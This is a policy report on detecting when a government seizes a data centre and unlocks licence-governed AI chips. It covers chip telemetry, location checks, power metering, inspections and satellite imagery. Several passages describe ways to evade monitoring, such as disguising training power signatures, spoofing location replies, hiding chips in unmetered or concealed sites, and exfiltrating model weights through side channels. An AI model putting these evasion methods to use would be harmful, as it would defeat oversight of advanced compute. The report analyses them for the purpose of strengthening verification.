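Licence requests are also weak evidence that chips are still working. A nonce is only a random number, and a block without a secret can't sign it, so the keyholders can't tell whether a request came from a working chip. This doesn't weaken the lock, since a licence for an invented nonce unlocks nothing. But keyholders who want to count chips by their renewals would need an attestation with every request, and the block would then need a private key again, with its risks.

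### Fleet Intelligence

As of early December 2026, the closest thing to a heartbeat in wide commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre chips. NVIDIA (2026) describes a small program, or agent, that runs on the customer's servers and streams measurements to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The measurements include power, temperature, utilisation, memory errors and the state of links between chips. The service also checks whether drivers and firmware match across the fleet, and its dashboard shows how many chips are online. Nvidia published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

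Nvidia designed the service to help operators get more work out of their chips, but much of this data would also help detect a seizure. Keyholders would want to know, for example, if the number of chips reporting fell abruptly or the firmware changed across a whole site.

Use of the service was originally voluntary. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to work as a serious anti-smuggling control because operators could decline to take part. But earlier in 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

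On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive appeared at a Senate hearing on chip exports, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States. They will have to use it during audits to show the US Commerce Department which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the company said that it would also check customers' sites after delivery and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The single site in the running example has about that many.

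TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave neither a timetable nor a method for checking locations in the audits. It also reports that the service supports three generations of chips but offers attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That excludes the H100, which belongs to the older Hopper generation. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company disclosed no procedure or penalty for customers who fail to comply.

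Fleet Intelligence collects reports through an agent that runs on servers the operator controls. The reports go to the customer and to Nvidia's cloud service, although Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data. The Commerce Department would see the records during an audit. Fleet Intelligence is not a licensing system and has no independent keyholders. Jacobs notes that it cannot disable a chip or change the chip's behaviour, so a chip that stops reporting keeps working.

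If a foreign government seized a site that used the tool, Nvidia might notice within hours and could alert the US government. If the US government seized a site on its own territory, it would have authority over both the company receiving the data and the department auditing it. No other state would have a right to see any of this information.

Relying on one company's records is risky even without a seizure. Huang said Nvidia had counted every chip deployed by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is under investigation over suspected smuggling and denies wrongdoing. According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Bloomberg later reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia had disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short.

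### Checking where a chip is

Location checks limit how far away a chip can be, which an ordinary heartbeat doesn't do. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay sets an upper limit on the distance, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most 750 km away, since the signal has to make a round trip. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and answers a server there that quickly, it can't be in Beijing.

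GPS would be less useful because its signals rarely get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, Nvidia's optional location feature measures communication delays to servers that the company runs.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, estimates that a software-only location verification scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Using existing cloud servers might remove much of that expense, since a demonstration with H100s used Google's. Even $12.5 million a year is small for an industry in which a single large data centre costs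 billions.

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared having chips signal their position with on-site inspections and sworn statements from companies. It concluded that signalling was the cheapest option, according to Infobae, which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*. The magazine also considered signalling the hardest to evade.

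For governed chips, these checks would help mainly against diversion to another country. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checking where a chip is from checking who uses it and what for. An open seizure or a quiet takeover changes the user, and perhaps the use, without moving the chips. A government could also move chips to a secret building 100 km away and still keep them inside the 750 km circle. If it kept them offline there, the landmark servers would get no reply, and the keyholders would again have to decide what the lack of a reply meant.

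### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced would require location verification for exported AI chips within 180 days. The government would then study additional mechanisms, such as protection against tampering or the ability to slow chips down, and could make them compulsory within two years.

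The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had not endorsed it by then, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval the measure needed agreed to include it in the final defence package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the package had not yet been published or voted on, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

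Eastland describes a fairly flexible requirement, under which the Commerce Department would have to mandate a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. A 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee also required licensed exporters to tell the department promptly if they received credible information that a chip was not at its authorised location. An amendment the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June added consultation with outside experts and a report to Congress within 210 days of enactment.

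These provisions would give the US government more information about chips in other countries. The export rules don't cover chips that never leave the United States, so the Act would not help detect a seizure there. Under the draft, exporters would also report to an official, not to the public or other governments.

### Objections and replies

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. Freedom Bunker relays a Semafor report in which former staff members said Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that tracking would require entirely new technology.

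The evidence since then mostly favours the other side. Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, and Nvidia now sells a service that can locate chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly do it. However, they put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. The timetable is more doubtful. Some critics consider 180 days unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, while IAPS thinks a software version could be ready in as little as six months.

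Nvidia's warning that tracking would be easy to fool with false signals is a stronger objection here. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter smugglers, who would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips at once. Dorsey (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that an attacker can lengthen the delay in a chip's reply but not shorten it, and that a slow reply is itself suspicious because it widens the area in which the chip might be.

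Both replies are reasonable against a smuggler, but a government that has seized a whole data centre has more engineers, plenty of time with the chips and control of the local network. It also has less to fake, because the chips are in the right place.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises another objection, that location features would give attackers new ways into the systems the chips power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the checks would reuse attestation features that modern chips already have and Nvidia sells for other purposes. It adds that the bill does not require a kill switch. This is a good answer for location checks but would not be one for governed compute, where the purpose of the licence is to make it possible to stop a chip.

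Companies also fear losing foreign customers. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI objects that a version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would report what customers run on their chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are, and that data centres without an internet connection could use periodic on-site audits instead. Audits would make the law easier for these data centres to accept, but nobody outside would hear from them between visits.

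According to Infobae, Foster intends to propose a law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would be closer to governed compute than anything in the current Act. Unless the law also required several independent parties to sign each licence, a government that issued the licences could still approve its own use of seized chips, and no missed renewal would reveal the seizure.

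## Power meters, cameras and inspectors at the data centre

An operator can fake a chip's messages but can't run the chip without electricity. Power meters, cameras, seals and inspectors at a known site provide evidence that doesn't depend on those messages. Most of the designs come from research on how rival states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. It mainly covers how to tell whether an operator is doing forbidden work, not whether a government has seized the site or broken the locks.

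### Full power after the licences lapse

If a site still draws full power weeks after its last licences ran out, somebody has probably unlocked the chips, because locked ones would have stopped or slowed down. A meter can show this even if nobody outside knows what the chips are computing.

Licences in Petrie's embedded design expire through use, so keyholders would need to count running time since the last renewal. If they had capped each chip's allowance at 14 days, a fifteenth day at full power would break the rules, even if the days weren't consecutive.

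There are a few innocent explanations to rule out. Some keyholders might have signed licences without telling the others. The operator might have installed ordinary, ungoverned chips, or engineers might be testing the electrical system with dummy loads. Checking for ungoverned chips or dummy loads would probably take a visit.

This evidence is strong but tends to arrive late. After an open seizure, the last licences would run out within about two weeks, the chips would stop, and the site's power use would fall. It would rise again only when unlocked chips started to run. In the earlier example, a workshop produced 400 unlocked chips a day. If the government switched them on as they were finished, 1,000 would be running after two and a half days and 10,000 after 25, so a meter that could register 1,000 chips would give about three weeks' notice before 10,000 were running. But a large training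 run needs all its chips at once, so the government could leave them off until it had enough, and power use would then first rise at the end of the delay window.

If the locks hold, a seized site may use little power. Engineers trying to break the locks need only as much electricity as a laboratory uses, so they could be at work even while low power use seemed to support the government's promise to respect the licences.

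In a quiet takeover, the keyholders keep signing licences, so a site running at full power looks normal. The keyholders could test the locks by withholding licences from 5,000 chips for a day and checking that power fell by about 5 MW. If it didn't, that would reveal a broken lock. But a government that had unlocked those chips would know which ones lacked licences and could switch them off for the day, so a fall in power wouldn't prove that the locks still work.

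### How accurate the meter must be

Suppose the locked chips at the example site are switched off, and a meter is accurate to 1% of the site's full 100 MW. The meter could be off by as much as 1 MW, the power of about 1,000 H100-equivalents, so a group of that size starting up would be only just large enough to register. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the draw of 100,000 H100s higher, at about 130 MW, but 1% of the site's full power would still correspond to 1,000 chips.

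Locked chips might stay switched on, however. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulate accelerators that each draw a fixed 250 W, plus up to 850 W when working. At those rates, 100,000 locked chips would draw 25 MW while idle, and nearly 1,200 would have to start working at full power to add 1 MW. Cooling also uses more power in hot weather, so watchers would need to know how much the idle site's power normally varies.

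A power meter accurate to within 1% would still be good enough to reveal the unlocking of the 10,000 or more chips needed for frontier training, but it could miss the few needed to run a stolen model.

Rougher methods are much less useful. An outside estimate of power use, for instance from heat seen from orbit, could be too high or too low by a factor of two. The table uses the same simulated chips.

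| State of the site | True power | Possible estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All chips locked but switched on | 25 MW | 12.5–50 MW |
| 10,000 chips running | 33.5 MW | 17–67 MW |
| All chips running | 110 MW | 55–220 MW |

An estimate of 40 MW could mean that every chip was locked or that 10,000 were running. The method would show little more than whether the site as a whole was operating.

Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the electricity that goes to each server, which would help more than a slightly better meter on the main supply. With eight chips to a server, the example site would need 12,500 of these meters, but keyholders could then compare each server's power use with the licences for its chips. One unlocked server drawing 8 kW would be easy to notice if its neighbours were off.

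### Forbidden work on licensed chips

While licences are valid, a government could replace a customer's training run with its own, and the total on the meter might not change, because forbidden work can draw the same power as permitted work. Power readings also don't show how much useful computation the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip may use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its computing capacity, and that the relationship with power is complicated. Coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calls it an open question how tightly power readings can limit hidden computation, and derives a conservative upper bound.

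The pattern of power use over time may reveal more. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at the same pace. Running a finished model, called inference, doesn't produce this regular cycle.

Kimpson and colleagues wrote software that follows this rhythm as it drifts, and tested it on simulated readings from a data centre's main supply. The software needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings. They also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the software caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good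 model with this disguise took 93–267% more computing power.

The 96% result comes with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each five-minute period, or nearly three false alarms a day at an honest site. Combining a day's readings reduces the chance to 0.1% a day, or about one false alarm in three years, which would easily justify waiting a day. But the results have not yet been confirmed at a real data centre, and the software would also react to other equipment with a similar rhythm.

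Sensors on individual chips are faster. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses a classifier, trained on examples of different kinds of work, to detect first whether a chip is doing AI work and then whether that work is training or inference. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200, recorded the chip doing permitted work, and had software flag anything that looked different. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

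The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip at the example site had its own probe and the same rate held, there would be about 270,000 false alarms a day. That rate is uncertain because it rests on a single alarm, but watchers would clearly have to combine evidence from many chips before acting. The method also depends on an untampered recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator corrupts it, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure.

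These techniques would be most useful at a site licensed only for inference, where any training is a violation. If the site is allowed to train models, the rhythm of its power use shows that a training run is under way but not who ordered it. A secret legal order to the operator would not show up in the power readings.

### Who owns the meter

After a seizure, readings from the operator's meter are weak evidence, because the government controls the operator. The local electricity company has a separate meter for billing, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that using its data requires the utility's cooperation, and the seizing state could order the utility to withhold or alter its readings. Billing data is also usually too coarse to show the one-second cycle in power use during training.

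Scher and colleagues argue that electricity data is easier to share internationally because it is less sensitive than most intelligence. They expect an unusually high reading to lead to an in-person inspection. That seems reasonable for a state that wants to demonstrate its honesty, but a state that has just seized a data centre would have good reason not to share the data or admit inspectors. Other governments could try to obtain grid data by espionage or measure activity on the grid themselves, as Wasil and colleagues suggest.

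Generating electricity on site weakens the sign further, because that power never passes through the utility's meter. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data centre in a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough to run the example site. Even backup generators could hide part of the load. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to look for unmetered generators and hidden cables, and to compare the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

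Outsiders could install their own sealed meters on every cable and generator instead of relying on the utility. Kimpson assumes that the verifier controls the probe and the operator cannot touch it. This is plausible while inspectors are present, but a government with soldiers in the building could remove the probe at any time.

### Monitoring the network

A network tap is a device that reads the data passing through a cable. Taps between server racks could help show whether chips were training together, because training requires them to exchange large amounts of data. Taps on the cables leaving the data centre could show that it had stopped serving customers, or that someone was copying a model off the site.

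According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest version of these taps would intercept all communication between chips, which would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. The taps would also need unencrypted data or the decryption keys to check what the chips are computing. A seizure may be easier to notice, because a sudden change in traffic volume is visible even when the contents are encrypted.

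A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under ten minutes. A tap could record the transfer, but nobody would have time to stop it unless the connection had a speed limit.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would capture all traffic entering or leaving a cluster so that others could verify it later. The record would be useful for an audit, but it could give warning of a seizure only if someone read it during the delay window.

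A government might also try to send data around the taps. In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies AI risk, proposes metal enclosures, signal jammers, sensors, guards from several countries and unannounced inspections. These are meant to limit hidden communication to a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, copying the same model would take more than three years. The report estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster. At $30,000 a chip, the example site's chips cost $3 billion, so 1% would be about $30 million, not counting guards and inspectors.

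The MIRI estimate comes from a three-week study, not a working installation. It also assumes an opponent who would be worse off if caught. The defences might deter a quiet takeover, but they wouldn't stop a government willing to seize the site openly.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network within a data centre. Engineers would divide the chips into small groups, perhaps 128 each, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The site could still run finished models, but large training runs across it would be very inefficient. A government that seized the site would have to rewire it before training at full speed. Cameras could record the rewiring, so the seizure would be visible for longer.

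### Seals, cameras, gates and inspectors

Opening thousands of chips is physical work that people may see or cameras may record, even if every heartbeat looks normal. The table lists the main instruments and what each could register during a seizure or unlocking. Any times given are Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of how long it would take to get the mechanism ready.

| Instrument | What it could register | Readiness |
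|---|---|---|
| Site power meter | Chips running after licences lapse | Standard meters may be enough, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Power and network sensors near the chips | Which chips are working, and perhaps on what | 1–3 years |
| Tamper-evident seals | An opened chip or server | 1–5 years |
| Cameras | People removing chips or rewiring racks | Already common, but inspectors would need their own or access to the operator's |
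| Monitored gates | Chips leaving, or new equipment arriving | Under 2 years |
| Visiting inspectors | Missing chips and broken seals | Under 1 year for counting chips |

Two years after those estimates, the power experiments described above still involve individual chips or simulated data centres. Scher and Thiergart say that making enough sensors for the world's AI chips could take many more months or a couple of years. Cameras and inspectors could be in place much sooner if governments granted access.

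Seals reveal tampering only if someone checks them. Suppose inspectors examine 300 randomly chosen chips at the example site and notice every broken seal. If engineers have opened and replaced 1,000 chips, the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to 70% with 400 opened chips and 14% with 50. The checks would therefore be likely to reveal a large workshop, but not the few chips opened to develop a method.

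Under START, an American–Soviet nuclear arms treaty, inspectors continuously watched what left certain weapons factories. Inspectors could do the same at a data centre's gate, checking vehicles and packages for chips. If engineers took 500 chips a day to a workshop elsewhere, the inspectors would have a good chance of finding some on the first day. If the workshop was inside the fence, gate checks would not find the chips, and cameras would matter more.

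The speed of any warning depends on how the data leaves the site. Baker and colleagues suggest disconnecting sensors from the internet and having inspectors read the records during supervised visits, as the IAEA does. This protects the operator's secrets but can use up much of the delay window. If inspectors came every 30 days, a sign would go unseen for 15 days on average, which is half of the visible phase in the quiet takeover. The instruments could instead send short signed messages confirming that they were working and undisturbed, while the detailed recordings stayed on site.

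Resident inspectors avoid the wait between visits. They could notice soldiers at the gate within minutes, and might also notice a new team, a locked room or racks that nobody would let them examine. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for governing or verifying AI and found that seven included on-site inspectors, five included tamper-proof cameras and four included sensors outside the chip.

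Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because someone can cut the power to a whole facility from one place. But after a seizure, the government would control the shutoff, and inspectors could only report that it had refused to cut the power.

### When a government removes the instruments

A government that openly seizes a site may cover the cameras, disconnect the meters and send the inspectors home, but this would be one of the fastest signs of the seizure. The expelled inspectors could report what they saw the same day. Although a single camera can fail by accident, the loss of every instrument and the expulsion of the inspectors would be hard to explain as a fault.

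Removing monitoring equipment is strong evidence that a government no longer accepts monitoring, but it doesn't show what the government will do next. It might want to protect military secrets, gain leverage in a negotiation or start trying to unlock the chips. If it did start unlocking them, outsiders would no longer have the instruments that could show its progress. North Korea left inspectors in a similar position when it removed seals and cameras from its nuclear sites.

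The government also chooses when to remove the instruments. If it prepared on sample chips at another site and expelled the inspectors only on day 80 of the 90-day window, other states would have just ten days to respond.

The government may also have a plausible excuse for removing the monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that sensors and taps could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, so a government could claim to have found one. Other states might then spend weeks arguing about whether the claim was true.

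An agreement could shorten that argument by settling in advance what removal means. Baker and colleagues note that states could define a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation and presume that it indicates a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Keyholders could then stop renewing licences as soon as the instruments stopped reporting, without first proving that anyone had tampered with the locks. To allow for genuine faults, the agreement could give the operator a day or two to let inspectors back in and restore the equipment.

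## What satellites can and cannot show

A government that expels inspectors and disconnects their instruments still can't easily stop other countries' satellites from passing overhead. Satellites need no cooperation from the state below, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, whereas drones and aircraft need access to its airspace.

Analysts could use satellites to watch a known data centre for changes, or to search for a hidden site that a government had moved chips to. Watching a known site is much easier, because analysts know where to point the camera and what the site normally looks like.

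### What a picture of a known site could show

The resolution of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 50 cm, a lorry 12 m long and 2.5 m wide fills about 120 pixels and is easy to recognise, while a person fills one or two and is not. In the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have a resolution of 10 m, the same lorry covers less than a third of one pixel.

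Optical satellite images record reflected sunlight. At a resolution of 50 cm or better, a trained analyst can use them to identify substations, rows of generators, cooling towers, roads and vehicles at large data centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Identifying the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires a resolution finer than 30 cm.

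Satellite images can contradict official statements. The company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in August the metal frame still appeared to be nearing completion. At Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for 15. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints. The study argues that satellite images could also have revealed them.

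Neither case involved a seizure, but similar evidence might appear during one. The examples in this table are extrapolations.

| Event | What an image might show | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers or police take over | Military vehicles, roadblocks, new fences | A security alert or an exercise |
| Chips leave the site | Lorries at the loading bays | Routine replacement of old servers |
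| The site gets its own power supply | New rows of generators or turbines | Expansion, or an unreliable grid |
| Most chips stop running | Cooling fans at rest, less heat | Maintenance |

No satellite image can show who holds the licence keys. Nor can one show whether the chips have valid licences, because a licensed chip and an unlocked one give off the same heat. A quiet takeover need not change anything outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group compiles its public database of AI data centres, acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes does not reveal who uses it.

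### Revisit times, cloud and radar

Revisit time is the interval between a satellite's chances to photograph the same place. Suppose a satellite passes over the example site once a day, and cloud hides the site on 60% of days at random. Analysts would wait two and a half days on average for a clear picture, with an 8% chance that the first five days are all cloudy. In reality, cloudy days cluster together, so the longest waits would be longer than this example implies.

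A daily satellite picture is good enough for detecting lasting changes, such as new generators, but poor for detecting brief events. If lorries spent two hours at the loading bay, the satellite would have about a one in 12 chance of passing over while they were there, even without cloud. A government that knew the satellite's orbit could also load the lorries when it was not overhead.

Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. They could reveal new buildings, fences and vehicles, but they don't measure heat. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar as a subject for further research, so it's still uncertain how much radar would help in monitoring a data centre.

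Recent high-resolution images cost between hundreds and several thousand dollars each. At $1,000 an image, daily pictures of one site for the 90-day delay window would cost $90,000. Covering all 96 sites that Epoch AI covers would cost about $8.6 million, which a government could afford but most newspapers could not.

Public researchers look much less often than that. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, slightly smaller than the example site. By November 2026 Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images of it. The published timeline has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, a gap almost three times as long as the delay window. Such a gap matters little for tracking construction, but a government could seize and unlock chips within that time.

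### Whether the cooling is running

The Federation of American Scientists concluded that optical images are better for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes on the outside. Parked cars, for example, show only that staff are probably there.

Epoch AI's work at Horinger is somewhat more encouraging. Its analysts judged three buildings to be operating, partly because coloured fringes had appeared around the fans on their cooling towers. These fringes form because satellites often record different colours a fraction of a second apart, and a spinning blade moves in between. In March 2026, water vapour above some of the first building's towers suggested that the building was still running. Another building had no visible vapour above its towers, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI concluded that it was not yet at full capacity. By 12 May there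 were fringes and parked cars there too.

After an open seizure, analysts without a power meter could use the same clues to see whether the chips stopped when their licences ran out and later started again. But if only 10,000 of the 100,000 chips were running, they would need about a tenth of the cooling, so only a few fans might be moving. Fans can also turn when the chips are idle.

Thermal cameras record the heat objects give off, by day or night. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, released a 3.5 m resolution image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The company says the image reveals near-real-time activity, including heat from the cooling systems and substations. It also claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can detect when a data centre starts operating.

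These are a vendor's claims, and a single image doesn't establish how small a change in activity the camera could detect. At 3.5 m resolution, each pixel covers about 12 square metres, so even a cooling fan 5.5 m across would fill only about two pixels. Such an image might show which bank of cooling equipment was hot, but little about individual machines. SatVu released the Texas image before it launched a new thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, so the image is not evidence of how well HotSat-2 works.

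SatVu also says that a future constellation could provide up to 20 revisits a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. If evenly spaced, the passes would be 72 minutes apart, so at least one would fall within the lorries' two-hour stop. But a lorry would cover only two or three thermal pixels and would be hard to identify.

### How Epoch AI estimates power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power a site could use. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units and fans, and measure their size. They then estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products and apply two formulas:

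IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power for the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

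At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

Other estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit can remove much more or less heat depending on its settings and fan speed, which an image doesn't show. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, its model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, since the researchers had used some of the same data to tune it. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

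Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

A more basic difficulty in noticing a seizure is that the method estimates a site's power capacity, not its actual use, so the estimate would stay the same if every chip stopped. Even in normal operation, average use is typically only 60–80% of capacity. The method would be more helpful if a government installed extra cooling, perhaps for ungoverned chips it planned to bring in.

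### Finding a hidden site

If a government moved the chips, analysts would have to find a building they had never studied. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how the difficulty of finding such a site changes with its size, assuming at first that nobody is trying to hide it.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment | Detection from orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Likely |
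| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Likely |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hospitals and hotels | Difficult |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Infeasible |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a group of towers beside such a small building would stand out. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12 m shipping container and has no distinctive features.

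The 10 MW boundary rests mainly on software that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real boundary could be well below 10 MW. The sample was also small, so the perfect score for large sites may overstate the software's accuracy. Software that recognised 20 sites out of 20, for example, might still miss about one in seven in the long run. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

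Finding data centres across a whole country is also harder than recognising one in a chosen image. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore suggest using satellites as a first filter. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to find unless their location is already known.

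Epoch AI's experience supports some of that caution. Its researchers usually learn of sites from news reports, company announcements or other databases, then use images to confirm and measure them. They recognised Amazon's buildings in Mississippi after reading which county to search. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. The rest could include a secret site, though it isn't necessarily hidden.

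Deliberate concealment makes all of these estimates less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. A government might put the chips underground or in a factory that already has large cooling towers. Seismic sensors could detect vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but only from close by, so they can be used to check a suspected site but not to search a whole country.

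A government could also spread 10,000 chips over ten ordinary-looking buildings. Slow connections between the buildings would make training less efficient, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect training across sites to become easier as low-bandwidth methods improve.

Analysts looking for seized chips would have some advantages over those searching for any secret data centre, because they would know roughly how many chips were missing and where they had been taken from. If a satellite image showed the lorries leaving, they could start by checking nearby buildings with enough power and cooling.

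### Moving the chips within the delay window

Building a large data centre from scratch takes far longer than 90 days. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning for most facilities, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. At Horinger, buildings took about two years from the start of the outer shell to nearly full operation. A government that started building on the day it seized the example site would probably still be working on the structure when the locks failed.

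The new site would therefore have to be ready, or nearly ready, before the seizure. Satellites might have photographed its construction for a year or more, but it would have looked like any other data centre. Analysts could ask why a large site had no known owner or customers, but that alone would hardly prove that a government planned to seize chips.

Once a building was ready, moving the chips there could be quick. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard rack that holds 72 chips, stands a little over 2 m tall and has a cross-section of about half a square metre. Ten thousand chips would fill 139 of these racks. Assuming, for illustration, that each lorry carried 16 racks, nine lorries could move them all.

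Installation would probably take longer. Epoch AI allows three months, about the length of the whole delay window, to fill one of the Horinger buildings with servers after construction. That building should add about 23,000 H100-equivalents, so a government rushing to install 10,000 might need less time.

Moving the chips to a new site might not give outsiders more warning. If engineers had to remove the chips to break the locks anyway, they could send each batch to the new site as they finished it, so that unlocking and installation happened in parallel. The move would lengthen the visible phase only if some of the installation had to wait until after the unlocking.

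### Who may see the pictures

Satellite images, however clear, help only the people who can get them. Two of the main suppliers of commercial satellite images, Planet Labs and Vantor (formerly Maxar), are American companies with US government contracts. Both restricted images of the Middle East after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

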